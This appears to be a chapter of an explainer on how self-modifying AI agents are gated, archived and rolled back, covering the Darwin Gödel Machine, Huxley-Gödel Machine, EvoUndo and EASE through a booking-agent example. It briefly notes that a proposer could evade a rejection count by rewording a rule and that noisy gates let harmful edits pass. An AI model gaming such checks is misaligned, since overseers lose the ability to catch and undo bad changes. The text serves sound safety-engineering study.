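The gate accepted the round 6 version even though it was supposed to prevent such losses. Nut assembly had succeeded on all five practice seeds in round 5. If it did so again when the next round began, the new version needed at least four successes to pass. A system with a true success rate of 30% would pass only about 3% of the time, but with 22 tasks and 15 rounds, a few such chance passes are likely. Every round also used the same five seeds, so the skills may have become fitted to those starting positions. Both tasks stayed well below their earlier level until round 13.

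A harmless edit can also look damaging when each version gets five attempts at a task. If two identical systems each have a 50% chance of success on every attempt, and their results are independent, the second will have at least two fewer successes than the first about 17% of the time. Using the same seeds for both probably reduces this noise but doesn't remove it, since the model can act differently from the same starting position.

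The rule also allows gradual decline. Each round compares the new version only with the previous one, so a task could lose one success per round and fall from five out of five to none in five rounds without breaking the limit. Occasionally comparing the new version with a frozen earlier one, on new seeds, would reveal this.

The study supports testing the merged system, but doesn't measure how much this second test contributes. The results come from a single run of 15 rounds. Wang, Jiang and colleagues removed parts of the failure analysis to see what those parts contributed, but every version they tried kept the gate and the second test. They also don't report how often a merged system failed after its parts had passed, so it's unclear how common conflicts like the one between the two identity edits are.

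The booking agency could use the same procedure, but without the allowance for losing one success in five. That loss is tolerable for a robot learning to fold towels. In the agency's replays, the lost success could be the case where a stranger tries to move Ana's flight, so the agency should reject the merged version if it fails that case even once.

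## Discarding, archiving and undoing changes

Many proposed changes fail the gate. AIDE² accepted seven of 99 rewrites, and the Self-Healing Harness rejected nearly half of the rules its agents proposed. A system can delete a rejected candidate, keep a record of it so that the proposer doesn't draft it again, or store the whole candidate as a starting point for later changes. It also needs a way to undo a change that passes the gate but later causes harm.

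### Deleting the trial and keeping a record

Most of what a trial leaves behind is best deleted. The sandbox's notes and dummy bookings have no further use, and they may contain details of the customers whose requests the agency replayed. The patch is worth keeping because it takes up almost no space. If the agency deletes it too, the proposer may draft the same rule about skipping the confirmation question the next time a customer is annoyed, and the agency will run the same trial again.

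A useful record contains the patch, the version of the agent it was tested against, and the kinds of request it broke. The proposer reads these records before writing a new patch. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system, in which the part that writes changes can read every earlier version of the agent and its test results. That part can also rewrite its own procedure, and during the experiments it added a persistent memory and a way to track performance.

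A record of rejections can also mislead the proposer. A rule that failed last month may work now that the agency has a confirmation button. Strict gates also reject some good edits by chance, and a permanent ban would make those mistakes final. But with unlimited retries, even a useless edit would eventually pass by luck. The gate can use the record to count attempts, then test resubmitted edits on fresh tasks and allow them a smaller chance of passing by luck. It should count reworded versions of a rule together, since a proposer could otherwise reset the count by changing a few words.

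### The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive

Some rejected candidates are worth building on. The first version of a confirmation button might confuse customers and score below the old question, even though one more edit would make the button better than the question. A system that always starts from the current version can't make that second edit.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues designed the Darwin Gödel Machine to keep such versions in an archive. It starts with one simple coding agent that can run shell commands and view or overwrite whole files. Each iteration works as follows.

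1. The system picks a parent from the archive.
2. A separate language model reads the log of a task the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent makes this change to a copy of its own code, which produces a child.
4. The system tests the child on coding tasks.
5. If the child runs and can still edit code, the system adds it to the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent. Otherwise the system discards it.

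To pick a parent, the system gives each archived agent a weight,

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n),

where α is the share of tasks the agent solves and n is the number of its children that can still edit code. An agent's chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. The left-hand factor favours agents with high scores, and the right-hand factor favours agents that have had few children. In an archive of three agents, the chances could look like this.

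| Score | Working children | Weight | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 0.100 | 24% |
| 40% | 0 | 0.269 | 65% |
| 20% | 0 | 0.047 | 11% |

The agent with the best score isn't the most likely parent, because the system has already tried four changes to it. The system picks even the weakest agent about one time in nine, and excludes only agents with perfect scores.

Testing is expensive (60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350 per agent), so the system does it in stages. Every child first attempts 10 tasks, mainly to show whether it can still edit code. On SWE-bench, a child that passes attempts another 50. If it solves more than 40% of these 60 tasks and is one of the two best agents in the archive, it attempts 140 more. A score of 50% has a standard error of about 6.5 points on 60 tasks, versus 3.5 on 200. The 60-task score is good enough for picking a parent, since a poor choice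 wastes only one iteration, but it would be weak evidence for a merge.

The discard rule is lenient, but it still removed many new agents. In the SWE-bench run, only 51.3% of the new agents could still edit code.

### What the archive added

After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50.0% of its SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20.0% for the starting agent. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the best agent reached 30.7%, up from 14.2%. The experiments used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini, so these scores are now dated. In the later ELITE experiments, which used a newer model, the agent solved 64% of its SWE-bench Verified tasks before it began improving itself.

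The Polyglot result also shows how selection inflates a score. The best agent solved 38.0% of the 50 tasks used during the search but 30.7% of the full benchmark. The starting agent, which had not been selected for its score, solved 14.0% of the 50 tasks and 14.2% of the full benchmark.

The gains carried over unevenly to other benchmarks and models. The agent that had evolved on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's score. When Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran it with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5% of 200 SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19.0% for the starting agent. But the agent that had evolved on Polyglot gained only about one point on that benchmark when they replaced o3-mini with either of two Claude models.

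To measure the archive's contribution, they ran the search with other ways of picking a parent. The Polyglot figures below come from the tasks used during the search.

| Agent that the system builds on | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Any archived agent, chosen by weight | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Always the latest working agent, with no archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |

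The version without an archive gained 3 points on SWE-bench and nothing on Polyglot. This comparison overstates the archive's benefit, because that version also has no gate. It keeps the latest agent even when it is worse than the one before, so a single bad change holds back every later agent. A version that always builds on the best agent is much closer to an ordinary merge gate, and the archive beat it by 10.3 points on SWE-bench and 8 points on Polyglot.

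Three runs of the full system on Polyglot had a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the 8-point gap. Higher spending may explain part of the larger gap, since a full SWE-bench run cost about $22,000 and took two weeks, while a run without the archive cost about $10,000.

The ancestry of the best SWE-bench agent suggests that the archive helped by keeping agents that scored lower than their parents. Changes at iterations 4 and 56 of its line both lowered the score below the parent's. A gate that rejected every decline would have ended this line at iteration 4. Either decline may have been noise, but the gate would still have rejected it.

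### Judging a version by its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine's selection rule is based on the assumption that an agent that solves more coding tasks will also write better changes to itself. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* argues that this is often not the case, so a version's own score is a poor guide to how well its descendants will do.

In a hypothetical example, two versions of an agent and their children are each tested on 20 tasks. Version A solves 10, and its two children solve 7 and 6. Version B solves 8, and its two children solve 11 and 12. The Darwin Gödel Machine would favour A, because A has the higher score and both have the same number of children. The Huxley-Gödel Machine uses a measure called clade metaproductivity, which pools the descendants' results. In biology, a clade is an ancestor and all its descendants. B scores higher on this measure because its children solved 23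 of 40 tasks, while A's solved 13 of 40.

A new version has no descendants yet, so the system has to estimate the success rate of its clade (the version and any descendants). *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) outlines the method, called Thompson sampling. The system represents each clade's success rate as a probability distribution, draws one random value from each, and generally expands the version with the highest value. A clade with few results has a wide distribution, which sometimes produces a high value and gives that version a chance to be expanded.

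*Huxley-Gödel Machine* also shows that, under certain assumptions, a system that knew the true value of this measure could simulate Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. A real system can only estimate the value, and in the ELITE comparison the Huxley-Gödel Machine did only slightly better than the Darwin Gödel Machine.

University of Cambridge's *who evaluates the evaluator* (2026) describes a later system that adopts the measure because some useful edits don't raise benchmark scores at once. In the booking agent, splitting one tangled booking tool into three might not improve any conversations, but it could make later edits easier to write. That is a good reason to build on the version, but the decision to merge it should depend on its own results, because customers deal with that version and not its descendants.

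### Archiving without deploying

An archive can keep versions under a looser rule without loosening the rule for using them. Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran every agent in an isolated sandbox with time limits and limited network access, and used none of the agents they discovered for real development work. A booking agency could likewise archive a version of its agent that buys tickets without asking, as long as no customer can reach it.

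This depends on where the agency stores the archive. If the archive is in a folder that the live agent searches for relevant notes, the agent may load a rejected rule during a conversation. The archive should therefore be kept where the live agent can't read it.

When a descendant of an archived version does well, the system has to compare it with the live agent. An improvement over its parent means little, because the parent may have been much worse than the live agent. The descendant may also have inherited the fault that got its ancestor rejected, so it needs to pass the checks its ancestor failed.

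### Why an old file may not undo a change

Suppose the booking agent raises the time it waits for an airline's reply from 30 seconds to 60 on Monday. On Wednesday, the agency corrects a baggage fee in the same settings file. On Friday, the agency learns that customers are giving up during the longer wait. Restoring Sunday's copy of the file would bring back the 30-second limit, but also the wrong baggage fee.

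The agency could reverse just that one setting, but the live file now contains 60 and no trace of the earlier value. *EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026) uses the same change from 30 to 60 to explain what a reliable undo needs. Before making the change, the system records whether the setting existed and, if so, its value. A recovery program can then restore the recorded value, here 30, or delete the setting if there was none before. A fixed instruction to "set the limit to 30" would be wrong for another copy of the agent that had been using 45.

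Some changes affect an order as well as a value. Middleware, for example, is a chain of small programs that each request passes through. An edit might insert a rate limiter, which restricts how many requests get through, at the front of the chain. Restoring a single old value can't undo this, so the recovery program has to remove the limiter and use the recorded positions to restore the original order. If the same edit then added a listener, which is code that runs when a particular event occurs, the program undoes the steps in reverse, removing the listener before it restores the chain.

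Sah and colleagues write the recovered state as

ŝ = u(m(s), w(s), r),

where s is the state before the change, m(s) is the state after it, w(s) is the record of prior values, and u is the recovery program. The receipt, r, identifies anything the change itself created, such as a network connection, which the system could not have recorded beforehand. The undo works if ŝ matches s, apart from details such as timestamps.

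EvoUndo tests whether a change can be undone before accepting it. It applies the change and then runs the recovery program in 10 different starting states, and the program must restore all 10. It then repeats the test on two sets of 20 states whose contents are hidden from the model, one of which includes unfamiliar structures such as deeply nested folders. The program must restore at least 19 of the 20 states in each set. EvoUndo also compares the state before and after the change to find its actual effects, so the model can't pass by omitting an effect from its list.

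### How often useful changes failed the undo test

Sah and colleagues had the model gpt-oss-120b write one change for each of 600 tasks. EvoUndo admitted 281 of the changes. Of the others, 122 did not work, and 197 worked but failed the undo test. Those 197 were 41% of the 478 changes that worked.

| What the change affected | Useful changes | Failed the undo test |
|---|---|---|
| Settings | 96 | 0 (0%) |
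| Tools | 85 | 47 (55%) |
| Middleware | 76 | 75 (99%) |
| Listeners | 100 | 9 (9%) |
| Files and connections | 61 | 35 (57%) |
| Several of these at once | 60 | 31 (52%) |

The overall 41% is a poor guide to any particular agent, because the tasks were divided evenly among these six groups. Changes like the one to the timeout never failed, while changes to middleware nearly always did.

Sah and colleagues attribute all but six of the failures to two causes. The model had to write its recovery programs from a fixed list of commands, and in 143 cases the list lacked a command that the undo needed, such as one for restoring the order of middleware. In another 48 cases, the commands were sufficient but the model lacked exact information about what its undo had left wrong. The researchers sorted the failures with a rule-based program that tried to build an undo from the original commands and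 then from an extended list. The program failed on the remaining six because of gaps in its rules.

The model then had up to four attempts to repair each undo, but could not alter the change itself. Basic feedback identified the affected part of the system and the type of fault. Detailed feedback also included the exact locations that still differed from the original state.

| Feedback and commands | Repaired, of the 48 with sufficient commands | Repaired, of the 143 with missing commands |
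|---|---|---|
| Basic feedback, original commands | 0 | 0 |
| Detailed feedback, original commands | 38 | 0 |
| Basic feedback, extended commands | 38 | 142 |
| Detailed feedback, extended commands | 34 | 133 |

Each remedy worked on the failures it was meant for. The two causes are less distinct than the study suggests, though, because the extended commands also repaired 38 of the 48 failures that the study attributes to poor feedback. Adding detailed feedback to the extended commands made the results slightly worse. When a second model, Qwen3.8-27B, was tested on 96 tasks, that decline did not recur. The two main effects were smaller with this model, at 47.9 points for detailed feedback and 37.5 points for the extended commands.

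An undo that works in a few states may still fail in others. On 300 new tasks, Sah and colleagues varied the number of starting states used to develop and check each undo. With 2 states, 16.8% of the apparent successes were false by their measure, and with 20 states they observed none. But the share of tasks that ended with a good undo fell from 49.7% to 35.0%. The stricter check can reject a good undo because it allows no failures. None of the 50 undos for listeners passed it, although 32 met the standard on the hidden states.

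### Saving only what the change altered

For ordinary files and settings, the agency can use a simpler method. Sah and colleagues compared EvoUndo with two kinds of snapshot on 300 tasks. In each task, a legitimate second change followed the one they wanted to undo, just as the baggage correction followed the longer timeout. An undo succeeded only if it removed the first change and kept the second.

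| Method | Second change in a different part of the system | Second change in the same part |
|---|---|---|
| Restore everything | 0 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
| Restore only what the first change altered | 300 of 300 | 159 of 300 |
| EvoUndo | 243 of 300 | 131 of 300 |

EvoUndo never succeeded where the targeted snapshot failed. It is meant for state that a system can't simply copy and put back, but the paper hasn't shown that it does better there. So at every merge, the agency should save the earlier version of exactly what the patch changed.

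When the second change affected the same part of the system, for example by adding another program to the same middleware chain, even the targeted snapshot failed nearly half the time. The agency can avoid such conflicts by undoing the latest changes first. But this also removes any good changes made after the bad one, and the agency then has to reapply and test them.

Undoing a change can also bring back a fault that a later edit assumes is fixed. Suppose the agency repaired the lookup tool so that a saved record no longer counted as "verified", and then merged the edit that skips the passport question. If the agency undoes the repair because lookups have become slow, saved records count as verified again and a stranger can change Ana's flight. An undo therefore needs a trial like any other change. In an emergency, the agency can switch off the affected feature while the trial runs.

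EvoUndo's guarantees cover only the state it models, such as settings, prompts, tools, middleware, files and managed connections. They don't cover outside services or programs beyond the system's control, so a sent email or a remote booking still needs the measures described earlier.

Undoing a rule also leaves behind what the agent learned while the rule was live. A booking agent that worked under a bad rule for two weeks may have written 30 notes about customers who like immediate bookings. A targeted undo is designed to preserve later changes, so it would preserve these notes too. The agent could then use them to draft the same rule again. The agency can prepare by labelling each note with the agent version that wrote it. After an undo, it can find the notes from those two weeks and check or delete them.

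### Finding the edit that did harm

The agency may know that something is wrong without knowing which change to undo. If complaints rise in a month when it merged 20 edits, restoring the previous month's agent would probably stop the complaints, but it would also remove any good edits among the 20.

*EASE* (Xiong and Tan, 2026) uses a more selective test. In its system, a curator model adds, rewrites and deletes skills for another model that does the tasks. To measure one edit, Xiong and Tan copy the edited set of skills and reverse only that edit in the copy. This restores the earlier version of a rewritten skill, removes an added skill, or puts back a deleted one. They then run the agent with both sets on the same held-out tasks. A better result with the copy suggests that the edit did harm.

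To test all 20 edits on 100 requests, the booking agency would need 2,000 conversations with the altered copies and 100 with the live agent. It can narrow the search first by checking which skills the agent loaded in the conversations that led to complaints. Xiong and Tan use a similar check to decide which of the curator's edits should receive credit during training. For each later task, they need only the log and one extra search to check whether the agent loaded the edited skill, or would have loaded the earlier version if it had still been there. If neither is true, the edit could not have directly affected the task.

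Such a check could rule out many edits. On ALFWorld, the set of simulated household tasks, the agent never loaded about a third of EASE's new or rewritten skills in the next 20 tasks. The check can't rule out edits to the booking agent's main instruction file, because the agent loads that file in every conversation.

Xiong and Tan used the restoration test to compare curators. On ALFWorld, EASE's edits raised the success rate by an average of 2.67 points, compared with 1.67 points for edits by curators trained for a single model. Each figure comes from 600 paired comparisons, 200 on each of three models, so the gains amount to 16 and 10 net successes. On the other two benchmarks, Xiong and Tan tested 50 edits per model on four tasks each. Four tasks are far too few to show whether a particular edit is harmful, so an agency trying to identify a single bad edit needs to test each one on many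 more requests.

Xiong and Tan also caution that these local differences don't divide the system's overall gain among individual edits. Edits can interact, as the lookup and passport edits did. With both live, reversing either one stops the stranger, so the test would attribute the whole problem to each of them. If two separate rules both tell the agent to skip the confirmation question, reversing one changes nothing because the other still applies, so both look harmless. If no single reversal explains the complaints, the agency can reverse edits in groups, starting with those that affect the same step of the conversation.
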